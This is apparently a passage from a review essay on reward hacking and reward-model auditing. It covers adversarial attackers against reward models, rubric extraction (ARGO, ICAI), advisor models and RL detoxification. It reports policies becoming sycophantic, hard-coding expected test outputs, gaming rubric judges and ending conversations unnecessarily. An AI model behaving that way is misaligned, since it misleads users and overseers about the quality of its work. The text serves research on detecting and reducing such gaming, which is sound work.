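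Choosing a different company's model only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies, so the best available second model may have much the same blind spots as the target. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges contradicted the human label on 38 items in one dataset. Independent errors would predict fewer than one such item, though unusually hard items could also produce such clusters.

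This is a serious limitation for social bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading reward models tend to score gender-stereotyped text above its opposite. If the target and the second model share this preference, an attacker loses reward for writing stereotyped text, and the repair leaves the preference in place.

### A direct comparison

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested Adv-RM alongside a method of their own. One of their tests measures sycophancy, here the habit of giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Another counts programs that cheat, for instance by hard-coding the expected test outputs. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

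| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on Beigi's attacks | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Beigi's full method | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM cut both kinds of exploitation substantially and kept more helpfulness than the other existing methods, which usefully confirms the approach in another team's tests. But it reduced exploitation by only 2 to 4 points more than a simple average of reward models did, and more than a third of the programs still cheated. Beigi and colleagues think this is because both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data, so both reward flattery. This is plausible, but they infer it from the results and don't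 report how often the two models overrated the same sycophantic answers. Adv-RM's 20-point reduction in sycophancy also suggests that the two models didn't entirely share this fault.

Their method also trains an attacker, but replaces the second reward model with a small classifier, the Auditor, which uses the target's internal activations to estimate the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. During the final training, the policy's reward is the target's score multiplied by $A^2$ (or $A^3$ for code). The average $A$ was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits, so with $A^2$ a typical genuine response keeps 79% of its reward and a typical exploit keeps 4%.

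Beigi and colleagues call a retrained reward model a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, and contrast it with the Auditor's continuous checking. The contrast is overstated, because they also freeze the Auditor during the final training, so a policy that trains for long enough could learn to fool it too. They concede that faults in the preference data may need a different remedy.

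### Labels from outside the reward models

Other methods judge which text is better without a second reward model. Tamber and colleagues use edits that can't improve a text, such as inserting an unrelated sentence, and penalise the reward model if it scores the edited version higher. The edited version is almost certainly no better than the original, but the method covers only the kinds of edit that developers think of, while Adv-RM doesn't need developers to list them.

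In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) train a policy on human comparisons with the labels reversed, so that it reliably writes bad answers. At each step they choose whichever likely next token the target reward model scores highest, which should produce a bad answer with a high score. A policy trained on the original labels and steered towards low scores produces good answers that the target underrates, a type of error that Adv-RM does not search for. Retraining the target on both kinds of answer made it more robust to padding, repetition and misspellings without reducing its accuracy on ordinary pairs. If the human raters liked flattery, though, the reversed policy would learn to avoid it, and the examples would not include flattering bad answers.

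Labels can be more reliable for reasoning tasks. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), an attacker writes faulty reasoning steps and earns 1 point if the reward model accepts a faulty step, 0 if it rejects it, and −1 if the step was actually correct. A program judges each step by comparing it with a reference solution. Most chatbot requests have no reference solution, but a model can still be checked for contradictions, since a model that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. However, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this check fails when models share an error and give answers consistent with it.

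To find faults that both reward models share, developers could reward an attacker for high scores from both and pay people to grade what it writes. Any bad answers people found would be shared faults, which Adv-RM's reward steers the attacker away from. An early proposal from 2016 was to search for responses on which a reward model and human annotators disagree. Bukharin and colleagues dismiss this as expensive and difficult, but their own repair needs only about 1,000 examples, compared with the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model.

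## Training a model to write down what a reward model rewards

An attacker like Adv-RM's can produce many answers that a reward model overrates, but someone still has to read them and work out what they have in common. With Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), Sodhi and colleagues instead trained a model to describe a reward model's preferences in words. ARGO's success is harder to check than an attacker's, because the accuracy of a description is harder to measure than a reward score.

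### How ARGO searches for a rubric

The policy in ARGO writes rubrics. A fixed judge grades pairs of responses by following one of them, and the reward model under study supplies the preferences that the judge should reproduce. The aim is to find the rubric that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{RM}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\mathrm{judge}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

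where $P_{\mathrm{RM}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{judge}}$ are the probabilities with which the reward model and the judge prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$. This is the same divergence as in the KL penalty, but here it measures how far apart two graders are on one pair. If the reward model's probability is $p$ and the judge's is $q$, the divergence is $p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$.

Suppose the reward model prefers the first response with probability 0.8 and the judge with 0.6. The divergence is $0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}$, or about 0.09 nats, and it would be zero if the judge's probability were also 0.8. A judge's probability of 0.99 gives a divergence of 0.43 nats, which is worse than the 0.33 from a probability of 0.4, even though at 0.4 the judge picks the response the reward model disfavors. A good rubric therefore has to reproduce how strongly the reward model prefers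 a response, not only which one it prefers. Sodhi and colleagues don't explain how they get a probability from a judge that reasons in writing. One way would be to run it several times and count the verdicts.

Each iteration has four steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of candidate rubrics. It may choose any relevant criteria, and a typical rubric describes several and adds a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to the training pairs. A rubric scores higher the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
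3. A reinforcement learning update makes the policy more likely to write high-scoring rubrics.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the policy's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

Because the last step rewrites the prompt, the policy can improve without any change to its weights. Sodhi and colleagues saw gains during training and from different rewrites of the prompt at the same stage. They don't report a run that only rewrites the prompt, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning.

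RLRE's generators sometimes drifted into gibberish. ARGO's objective doesn't reward readability either, but its published rubrics are all readable, probably in part because a rubric has to work as grading instructions.

### What the rubrics described

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two chat reward models. One learned from general users similar to ChatGPT's users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

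The general users' rubric ranked relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code or lists second, and accuracy fourth. It rated deliverables highly even if they contained minor inaccuracies. According to its list of biases, the reward model gives higher scores to answers that accept the user's premise and confirm the user's view in a confident tone, and it may penalise caution or a refusal to guess. The experts' rubric rewarded factual discipline and giving the exact answer with few extras. It penalised invented details, menus of options and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. It also favoured refusals of fewer than 60 words.

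Sodhi and colleagues call the general users' pattern mild sycophancy and compare the risk of training on it with the sycophancy OpenAI had seen in GPT-4o. But the two groups also rated different prompts and responses, so the contrast between them may not reflect preferences alone. If the experts saw more dangerous requests, their rubric would include more about refusals even if both groups had the same preferences. Scoring one shared set of pairs with both reward models would remove this problem, but Sodhi and colleagues don't report doing this.

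Other evidence suggests that a preference for flattery is common but not universal. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five strong reward models. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined the human choices that such models learn from in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. In one dataset, Community Alignment, framing things optimistically and leaving out criticism raised a response's win rate by 12 percentage points, whereas Reddit users preferred a critical stance. A reward model's sycophancy probably depends a good deal on whose choices it learned from.

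ARGO also described a reward model for web pages, trained on people's comparisons of how pages look. The rubrics gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model rated a page with a stronger layout higher even though it had broken buttons. This isn't surprising in a model trained on looks, but it matters to anyone planning to use its scores to train a model that designs web pages.

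The weight on content is odder, because the pages in each pair had the same content. A content criterion should rarely decide between them, so ARGO would get nearly the same agreement whatever weight the rubric gave it, and the stated weight may mean very little.

### What an accuracy of 76% means

On held-out data from the general users, ARGO's rubrics were about 76% accurate when the rubric writer was trained on the reward model's preferences, and about 64% accurate when it was trained on the users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out noise in those choices.

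This is plausible, but they don't say which labels they used to score the 64%. If they used the users' choices, the two figures could describe equally good rubrics. Suppose a user's choice matches the reward model's preference 77% of the time, and the rubric's disagreements with the reward model are independent of the user's. A rubric that agrees with the reward model on 76% of pairs would then agree with the user on $0.76 \times 0.77 + 0.24 \times 0.23$, or 64% of pairs. If they scored both kinds of rubric against the reward model, the gap is real, but the rubrics trained on the reward model's labels had an advantage because they were scored on the same kind of label.

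Even at the better figure, the judge disagrees with the reward model on about one pair in four. The rubric omits some of the reward model's preferences, or the judge misapplies the ones it includes.

The experts' rubrics became simpler over 1,000 training steps, and accuracy rose sharply twice. In the first 200 steps, the rubrics relied on "gates", rules that capped the total score, such as limiting a response with an invented citation to 3 points. Over the next 400 steps, they mostly used percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After that, most of the gates and weights disappeared, which largely left the judge to choose how to combine the criteria.

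Sodhi and colleagues say the early rules were brittle and easy to misapply, which probably explains part of the improvement. But readers learn less from a rubric without weights about how the grader settles a conflict between, say, brevity and completeness. The judge now makes that decision in a way nobody has written down, so accuracy can rise while the rubric explains less of the result.

### Extracting principles without reinforcement learning

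*Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI; Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does a similar job by prompting alone, and usually starts from human choices rather than a reward model. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and a model uses it to give feedback. ICAI reverses this process. A language model reads one pair of responses and the rater's choice, then proposes principles that might explain the choice. The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then uses each principle to vote on the training pairs, and the principles that best match the raters' choices form the constitution. To test the constitution, a judge applies it to new pairs.

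Findeis and colleagues also ran a check with reversed labels, which marked the answer people had rejected as the correct one. GPT-4o agreed with these labels 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one derived from 65 reversed pairs, so the principles must have contained information about the labels. With the original labels, the constitution gave no improvement because GPT-4o's choices already mostly matched the raters'.

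ARGO needs the same kind of check, because Sodhi and colleagues don't report how accurate their judge is without a rubric. Some of the 76% could come from preferences that the judge and the reward model already share.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) report the latest ICAI results in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. Their refined version, ICAI+, discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using examples of where each principle succeeds and fails. The table shows how often each version matched human choices on held-out pairs, averaged over three datasets and six sets of models.

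| How the principles produce a verdict | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| A judge reads the whole list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Each applicable principle gets one vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |

These figures don't show that ARGO's 76% is better, since agreeing with a consistent reward model is easier than agreeing with people. ARGO's 64% on raw choices is close to the ICAI results, which might mean that noise in human choices limits both methods, but the data and models differ. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that other search methods could optimise their objective but don't test any, so they haven't shown that reinforcement learning is the better choice here.

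Movva and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few recognisable features. They use a language model only after this, to name the features. A regression then estimates how each feature affects raters' choices after allowing for length. On average, the features capture 67% of the improvement over chance that a trained reward model achieves. The method also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as ICAI.

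Every method that learns from existing pairs can find only preferences for traits that vary between the responses, which is the same problem as the missing row in the toy judge's table. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) addresses this by creating the missing responses. A language model proposes a trait, and other models rewrite responses with and without it. The search keeps traits that raise the reward model's score but make responses worse according to a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then generates variations of the best candidates and repeats the process.

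They applied this search to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major reward-model benchmark at the time. The search began with one response that happened to contain a typo, moved on to doubled words and extra spacing, and finally found that the reward model often gives higher scores to text with triple spaces between words. A rubric trained on ordinary pairs would almost certainly have missed this. Skywork-V2-8B also rewarded details about events that never happened, and responses telling believers in conspiracy theories that their vigilance showed responsible scepticism.

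The weak point is that Claude's subjective judgments determine what counts as a bias. The ten traits that passed the final test include suggesting that someone in distress see a mental health professional, which many people would call good advice.

Wang and colleagues also found that the reward model did not clearly favor lists across a broad mix of prompts but strongly favored them when users asked for how-to guides. ARGO writes a single rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge can be too coarse. They suggest adding criteria that depend on the prompt.

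### Agreement and real reasons

A rubric can predict a preference well and still misstate the reason for it. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. A rubric that penalised environmental advice would predict these choices, but 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model trained on the data might learn to penalise all environmental advice or only irrelevant mentions of it. These rules would give different results only on prompts where sustainability matters.

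Editing the responses is a better test of an explanation. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. For each explanation, they added the trait it named to the worse response and removed it from the better one, then checked whether the first score rose and the second fell. They then used Direct Preference Optimisation to train the models to favour explanations that passed both tests.

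One explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that attribute their information to a source. Adding "According to the statement" to a two-word answer raised its score from −1.82 to −0.62, and removing the phrase from the better answer lowered its score from 2.27 to 0.86. The first edit also corrected a singular noun to a plural, so the increase may not be due to the phrase alone.

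He and colleagues tried three explainers on each of three reward models. Between 82% and 92% of the explanations correctly indicated which response the reward model preferred, but only 38% to 48% passed both editing tests. These tests were lenient, since any movement in the right direction counted and an edit with random effects would pass both about a quarter of the time. Some failures may come from clumsy edits rather than false explanations. Still, the gap is too large to treat a correct prediction as proof that an explanation gives the reward model's actual reason. Sodhi and colleagues don't report an editing test for ARGO's rubrics.

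Different descriptions can also fit equally well. Clifford and colleagues had two models write constitutions, or lists of principles, for the same dataset of conversations, PRISM. One list favoured understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while the other favoured inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. Judges using these lists matched 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out human choices, respectively. Many of the principles were so narrow that they rarely applied (in the first list, half were relevant to about 2% of training pairs or fewer), so the judges probably decided most cases by their own preferences.

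Researchers could examine this problem using the rubrics ARGO already produces. Sodhi and colleagues track the accuracy of the 50 best rubrics at each stage but publish excerpts from only one of the top scorers for each group. A criterion that appears in nearly all 50 would deserve more trust than one that appears in a single rubric.

A description's meaning also depends on who applies it. With the original ICAI principles, a judge that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote on only 73% of pairs, and ICAI+ raised this to 78%. Different models applying the same single principle agreed on the favoured response about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% when one model repeated the task. ARGO therefore recovers a rubric for one particular judge, and another judge or a person could read the same words and grade differently.

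### Editing a description, and gaming it

A rubric could let developers delete a line, such as the one about accepting the user's premise, and train a better model on the edited version. Sodhi and colleagues haven't shown that this works, and they say it's unclear whether such edits would reliably improve the trained policy. They propose testing this by changing a rubric, training on a judge that follows it, and checking whether the targeted behaviour changes without new problems. One reason for doubt is that a judge that already tends to favour agreeable answers may go on rewarding them after the line is deleted.

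The closest evidence on training with learned rubrics comes from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Its system, Rubric-ARM, trains a rubric writer and a judge together on human preferences, and policies trained on its rewards improved on several benchmarks. But the policy described earlier, trained on one version of Rubric-ARM, learned to game its verdicts, so written criteria evidently don't prevent reward hacking. Neither experiment tested the effect of editing the criteria.

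Editing the training data has worked better so far. Movva and colleagues found that users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals even when the alternative was unsafe. Reversing up to 1,000 of these choices raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, with no clear drop in performance elsewhere.

He and colleagues used their explanations similarly, adding superficial traits to rejected answers and retraining three reward models on the results. On a test of resistance to reward hacking, one model's score rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, although the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. Resistance to sycophantic answers changed little, by +1.0, +3.8 and −2.4 points in the three models. Sycophancy seems much easier to name in a rubric than to remove from a reward model. Neither team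 trained a policy on its repaired reward models.

A description that helps an auditor also helps someone who wants an undeserved score. In He and colleagues' tests, adding a described trait to the worse answer raised its score 53% to 65% of the time. Someone gaming the score needs only one trait that works, while an auditor has to worry about everything the rubric leaves out.

Outsiders can't easily run ARGO on a company's private reward model, because they would need its preferences on many pairs. But some of the human data behind such models is public, and extracting principles from it is cheap. Clifford and colleagues estimate that their paper's final experiments cost about $250 in total.

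Findeis and colleagues also warn that, because several constitutions can fit the same choices, someone could pick the one that makes a demographic group look worst and present it as what those people think. Their software displays a warning about misinterpretation every time it generates a constitution.

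## Learning users' unstated preferences with the same pipeline

No one has written down the preferences that ARGO and ICAI try to describe, so their descriptions can't be checked against a correct answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing preferences and hiding them from the model. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with Advisor Models, a system whose pipeline is nearly the same as RLRE's. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that RLRE could reduce toxicity or bias. The Advisor Models results are more relevant to that suggestion than the original attack is, because the system is meant to give users what they want, not to fool a judge.

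### How the advisor learns

The *advisor* is a small model that writes a few sentences of advice, and the *student* is a frozen model that follows it. In the personalisation experiments, the advisor was Qwen2.5 7B and the student was GPT-4o mini. Training repeats four steps:

1. The advisor reads a task and a user's name, such as a request to review *Frankenstein* for Matei, and writes several different pieces of advice.
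2. The student gets the task with one piece of advice at a time and writes a review for each.
3. A program or a judge scores each review against Matei's hidden preference.
4. The training algorithm makes the advice behind the better reviews more likely.

As in RLRE, the score depends only on the final answer, and training needs no access to the frozen model's weights.

The algorithms differ. Asawa and colleagues used GRPO, which gives attempt $i$ in a group the advantage

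$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar R$ the group's average and $s_R$ the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, the better attempt always gets $+1$ and the worse one $-1$, however far apart the scores are, whereas RLRE's loss depends on the size of the gap. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the gaps, so this matters less in practice than it might seem.

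The rewards differ more. RLRE's judge scored responses by a rule that nobody had written down, and its scores rose without any gain in quality. Asawa and colleagues wrote their own scoring rule, so a higher reward means the user got more of the one thing it measures.

### Three hidden preferences

In the simplest task, each user wants reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words. If $L$ is the review's length and $P$ the preferred length, the reward is

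$$R=\frac{1}{1+|L-P|/P}$$

The formula favors short reviews. A user who wants 10 words gives a 20-word review a score of 0.5 and a 300-word review 0.03. A user who wants 1,000 words gives a 300-word review 0.59, and no review scores below 0.5 for being too short.

In another task, users want reviews at different reading levels, from elementary school to college professor, and GPT-5 mini checks whether a review matches the user's level. The last task is to write worked solutions to maths problems. Each learner likes or dislikes questions addressed to the reader, and likes or dislikes seeing more than one method. GPT-4.1 mini checks the solution, which earns 1 for satisfying both preferences, 0.4 for one and 0 for neither.

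| Hidden preference | Scored by | Best static prompt from GEPA | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review length | Word count | about 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Reading level | GPT-5 mini | 58% | 99.6% |
| Style of maths solution | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | 0.948 |

GEPA, a leading prompt optimiser, has a language model reflect on failed attempts and rewrite the prompt, producing a single prompt for every input. Its scores, taken from the first version of the paper, were statistically no better than the student's scores without advice. GEPA could query the reward as often as the advisor's training did, and its developers helped check the setup. A method that writes a profile of each user from sampled outputs also gained little or nothing.

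The advisor's results are close to perfect. A length score of 0.94 means missing the target by about 6%, and a maths score of 0.948 means that between 5% and 9% of solutions missed at least one preference. GEPA's 0.42 is roughly the score a student would get by writing in the same style for everyone. If the four combinations of preferences are equally common, any fixed style satisfies both preferences for a quarter of learners and one preference for half of them, so its average score is 0.45.

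### Stating the preferences outright

A static prompt can list each user's preference by name. Asawa and colleagues tested an "oracle" prompt that listed all the correct preferences, and the trained advisor still did better. They explain that with the oracle prompt, the student has to find the right entry and then follow it, whereas the advisor supplies only the relevant instruction, in words that work on that student.

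The difference was largest in a test with 100 users and randomly chosen lengths. The student scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with the oracle prompt and 0.85 with the advisor. If the preferred lengths were spread evenly, a model that wrote 250 words for everyone would average about 0.63, and no fixed length would average more than 0.65. The student with the oracle prompt therefore scored about what it would have by ignoring the list.

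This makes the oracle a weak baseline. An ordinary program could look up Matei's entry and give the student only the instruction to write 10 words. Asawa and colleagues don't report that comparison, but I expect the lookup would close much of the gap. The advisor is useful mainly when nobody knows the preferences well enough to list them.

Learning unstated preferences takes a lot of feedback. In the main length test, training went through 90 tasks five times for each user, and each of those 450 runs needed a group of scored reviews. With groups of eight, that is 3,600 scores per user, which a formula can supply but Matei would not.

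The advisor also identifies users only by name, and it was tested on new tasks but the same users, so a new user would have to be included in training. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, tried to avoid this by evolving one shared prompt that instructs a frozen model how to turn any user's history into a profile. On 200 new users in each of two benchmarks, the evolved prompt did no better than the handwritten prompt they had started from. It also did no better than a prompt evolved with the histories swapped between users, so the search had probably learned nothing about adapting to individuals. They used GEPA's method rather than reinforcement learning, and an advisor trained to read histories might do better.

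### What the advice reveals

The users' hidden preferences are known, so the advice can be checked against them. Matei's hidden preference was 10 words. Before training, the advisor wrote that Matei liked detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words. After training, it recommended 8 to 10. Alex wanted 1,000 words, and the trained advisor recommended exactly that.

So this kind of training can recover a simple preference and state it in readable words, which RLRE's preambles did only vaguely at best. But the advice for Alex also recommends discussing plot, characters and themes, none of which the reward measures. Someone who didn't know the hidden rule could easily mistake these for Alex's preferences.

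The student's habits can also distort the description. If a student always wrote 20% less than asked, the best advice for Alex would be to write 1,250 words, and a reader would wrongly infer that Alex prefers that length. Transfer tests suggest that the advice depends somewhat on the student. Advisors trained with GPT-4o mini also personalised GPT-5's answers in all three tasks, but less accurately for length and maths style, which Asawa and colleagues attribute to advice tailored to the original student. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the student, the length advisor raised the score from 0.433 to 0.836.

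The starting prompt helped by telling the advisor to think carefully about length. Without that hint, the score after five passes through the training data was 0.749 instead of 0.941, and it took 20 passes to reach 0.941. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only advice that the advisor happens to write. Advice about a review will eventually mention length, but a less obvious trait might take much longer to come up, or never do so.

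*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that a reward for a whole task doesn't show which advice to change. In its setup, an advisor model gives a student agent advice many times during one task. After an imperfect attempt, another model proposes corrections to the advice. The advisor then estimates how likely the student's recorded response was with and without the advice, and training mostly uses corrections where the advice clearly changed that estimate. This beat an advisor trained with GRPO alone by 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points on BFCL-v3, a test of tool use. A similar line-by-line comparison might show which parts of an RLRE preamble matter, although it would measure the effect on the advisor's predictions, not on the student.

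### What freezing the student preserves

Training a model on a narrow reward can damage its other abilities, and freezing the student is supposed to prevent this. Asawa and colleagues tested the student on MATH-500, a standard maths test, with the advisors trained on review length and maths style. Its accuracy was essentially the same as without an advisor. With GPT-5 mini as the student, the length advisor did no measurable harm in maths, translation or a coding test.

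The maths-style result is more informative because that advisor was trained to change how solutions look, and its reward didn't require them to be correct. The tests can't rule out small losses, though. On 100 problems, for example, an accuracy near 62% has a margin of error of more than 9 points either way. Bad advice can also mislead the student even though its weights are frozen, and untrained advisors sometimes lowered scores on specialised tasks.

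Asawa and colleagues trained the advisor for 20 passes to improve GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MATH-500 and found no significant gain. The reward showed whether an answer was right, but the smaller advisor apparently had no mathematical knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked.

Translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, had more room for improvement. The chrF score measures how closely a translation's character sequences match a reference. GPT-4o mini scored 33.23 alone, 32.60 with an untrained Llama advisor, and 42.52 after that advisor was trained. The untrained control shows that the gain came from training, not from the mere presence of advice. RLRE lacks this control.

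Asawa and colleagues also used this task to compare advice with direct training. They chose Qwen2.5 7B, whose weights they could change, as the student and a smaller model with 3 billion parameters as the advisor.

| Method | chrF |
|---|---|
| Student alone | 31.17 |
| Student with trained advisor | 38.98 |
| Student trained directly | 42.38 |

Advice achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training, and both scores were still rising when training stopped. There is no such comparison for the hidden preferences, so the figure may not apply to them. Some of the gain from advice may also come from the student copying the advisor's answer rather than being steered. In the paper's first version, Asawa and colleagues noted that the student often copied the advisor's output word for word on translation and other reasoning tasks. The trained advice for Matei likewise ends with a complete 11-word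 review of *Frankenstein*. RLRE's instruction forbids the generator to answer the question, so its results are easier to interpret in this respect.

### Tests with real people

All of Asawa and colleagues' users were invented. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested other ways of personalising a model with real users. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier, and each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings and also had ten learned vectors (lists of numbers) for each user, placed before the prompt. The second was fine-tuned on the pooled ratings alone. The third was given a written description of the user, and the fourth was a generic Llama model.

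| Model | Favourite after one response | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with personal vectors | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted with a user description | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Pooled training accounts for three-quarters of the best model's gain, so people's shared preferences mattered more than their individual differences. Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, and users rewarded this.

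Describing the user in the prompt made answers less popular, which shows that a sensible-looking prompt about a person can make things worse. This is a concern for a method that works entirely through prompts, but it doesn't show that trained advice would fail with real users. The descriptions were not optimised, the models were small, and much of the drop in popularity came from shorter answers.

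Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found something similar with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human annotators judged 54.6% of personalised responses no better than generic ones, even though the models had received only facts about the user that people considered relevant. However, the annotators were judging on behalf of other people and agreed only modestly with one another.

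Few people will score thousands of answers, so a practical system needs an automatic substitute for the user. Current substitutes predict individual preferences poorly. In Kirk and colleagues' study, GPT-4o played each participant and read the same four conversations. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for the person's own ratings. Its average ranking was almost right, but it put pooled training ahead of personal training, reversing the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

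Reward models trained on Zhang and colleagues' human ratings correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3. Several open-weight judges scored responses higher when they explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, though the human annotators barely cared about such mentions. An advisor trained on such a judge would probably learn to recommend phrases like "given your interest in machine learning".

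Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 users of a personalised research tool and identified nine kinds of error that their automatic judges had missed, such as overstating a user's expertise. When they used judges to predict the users' satisfaction, none did better than always giving the most common answer. They also found that only two of 31 personalisation papers at a major 2025 conference included studies with real end users.

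Later methods still mostly rely on substitutes for real users. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also personalises a frozen model from simple numerical rewards, but its users are simulated, and it lists real users and safety constraints as future work. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single number with written criticism from a model or a simulated student. In *From Correctness to Preference* (2026), 15 human experts preferred an agent trained with reinforcement learning on 20 personalised tasks, but they were not the users it was personalised for.

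Real users have supplied numerical rewards at scale in at least one case. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn "love" reactions in a live product, with at least a million prompts for each version tested. The most heavily optimised version received 28% more "love" reactions but also began ending conversations unnecessarily. Users presumably wanted to continue those conversations, but their reactions, though genuine, did not capture that preference.

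Better feedback over time would not prove that personalisation works either. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Changes in how close, competent and useful the model seemed came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised. Without a control group, researchers could easily attribute such changes to an advisor.

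### From review length to toxicity and bias

Advisor Models shows that the pipeline can learn a rule it was never given from scores alone. This is encouraging for alignment, but the experiments don't test the hardest part, which is getting reliable scores. A program can count words exactly, and even in the two tasks with model judges, the judges only make simple assessments of one or two traits. People disagree about what counts as toxic or biased, and an advisor trained on a toxicity classifier's scores would learn the classifier's mistakes along with its rule.

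Reducing toxicity would be easier in some ways, because a classifier can score millions of answers with little compute and a developer can ask for less toxicity in the starting prompt. But a trained advisor's advantage over static prompts might shrink or disappear. GEPA's static prompts failed on tasks where users wanted opposite things, whereas nearly everyone wants a general assistant not to abuse them. RLRE's generators also performed almost as well when they couldn't read the question. A fixed instruction to stay civil might therefore achieve most of the reduction in toxicity that a trained advisor would, and any fair test should include one. Advice for each input seems more promising for social bias, because mentioning someone's gender or religion can be relevant in one answer and prejudicial in another.

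The reward would also have to preserve usefulness. The length reward ignores quality, so any 10 words would satisfy it for Matei. Asawa and colleagues designed a better reward for an agent that fixes software in fewer than 40 steps. A failed fix earns 0, and a successful one in $n$ steps earns $0.5+0.5(40-n)/40$, so even a slow success earns more than a failure. A toxicity reward needs a similar condition, because a student that refuses every request never writes anything toxic.

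Freezing the student has a drawback here too. The student keeps its ability to write abuse along with its ability to do maths, so anyone who can send it requests without the advisor gets the original behaviour.

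## Lowering toxicity, and recovering the goal of a detoxified model

In their slides for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Alazraki and colleagues repeat their suggestion that RLRE could reduce toxicity. They also suggest writing a preamble for a whole task or domain, or placing the instructions after the question. Nobody seems to have published a test of a trained preamble writer on toxicity, though a small study would be easy to miss.

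The closest evidence dates from 2022. One team trained a model directly to lower its toxicity score, and another trained a second model to make an unchanged model's output less toxic.

### Training a model against a toxicity score

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained the model that writes the text. Their policy was a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues the text it is given. It wrote up to 20 tokens after each sentence opening from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 openings taken from web pages. A classifier scored the continuation, and PPO adjusted the policy. Their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, needs no critic because it compares each sampled continuation's reward with that of the continuation the policy produces by always choosing the most likely next token. A KL penalty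 with a self-adjusting β kept the policy's drift from GPT-2 near 18 nats.

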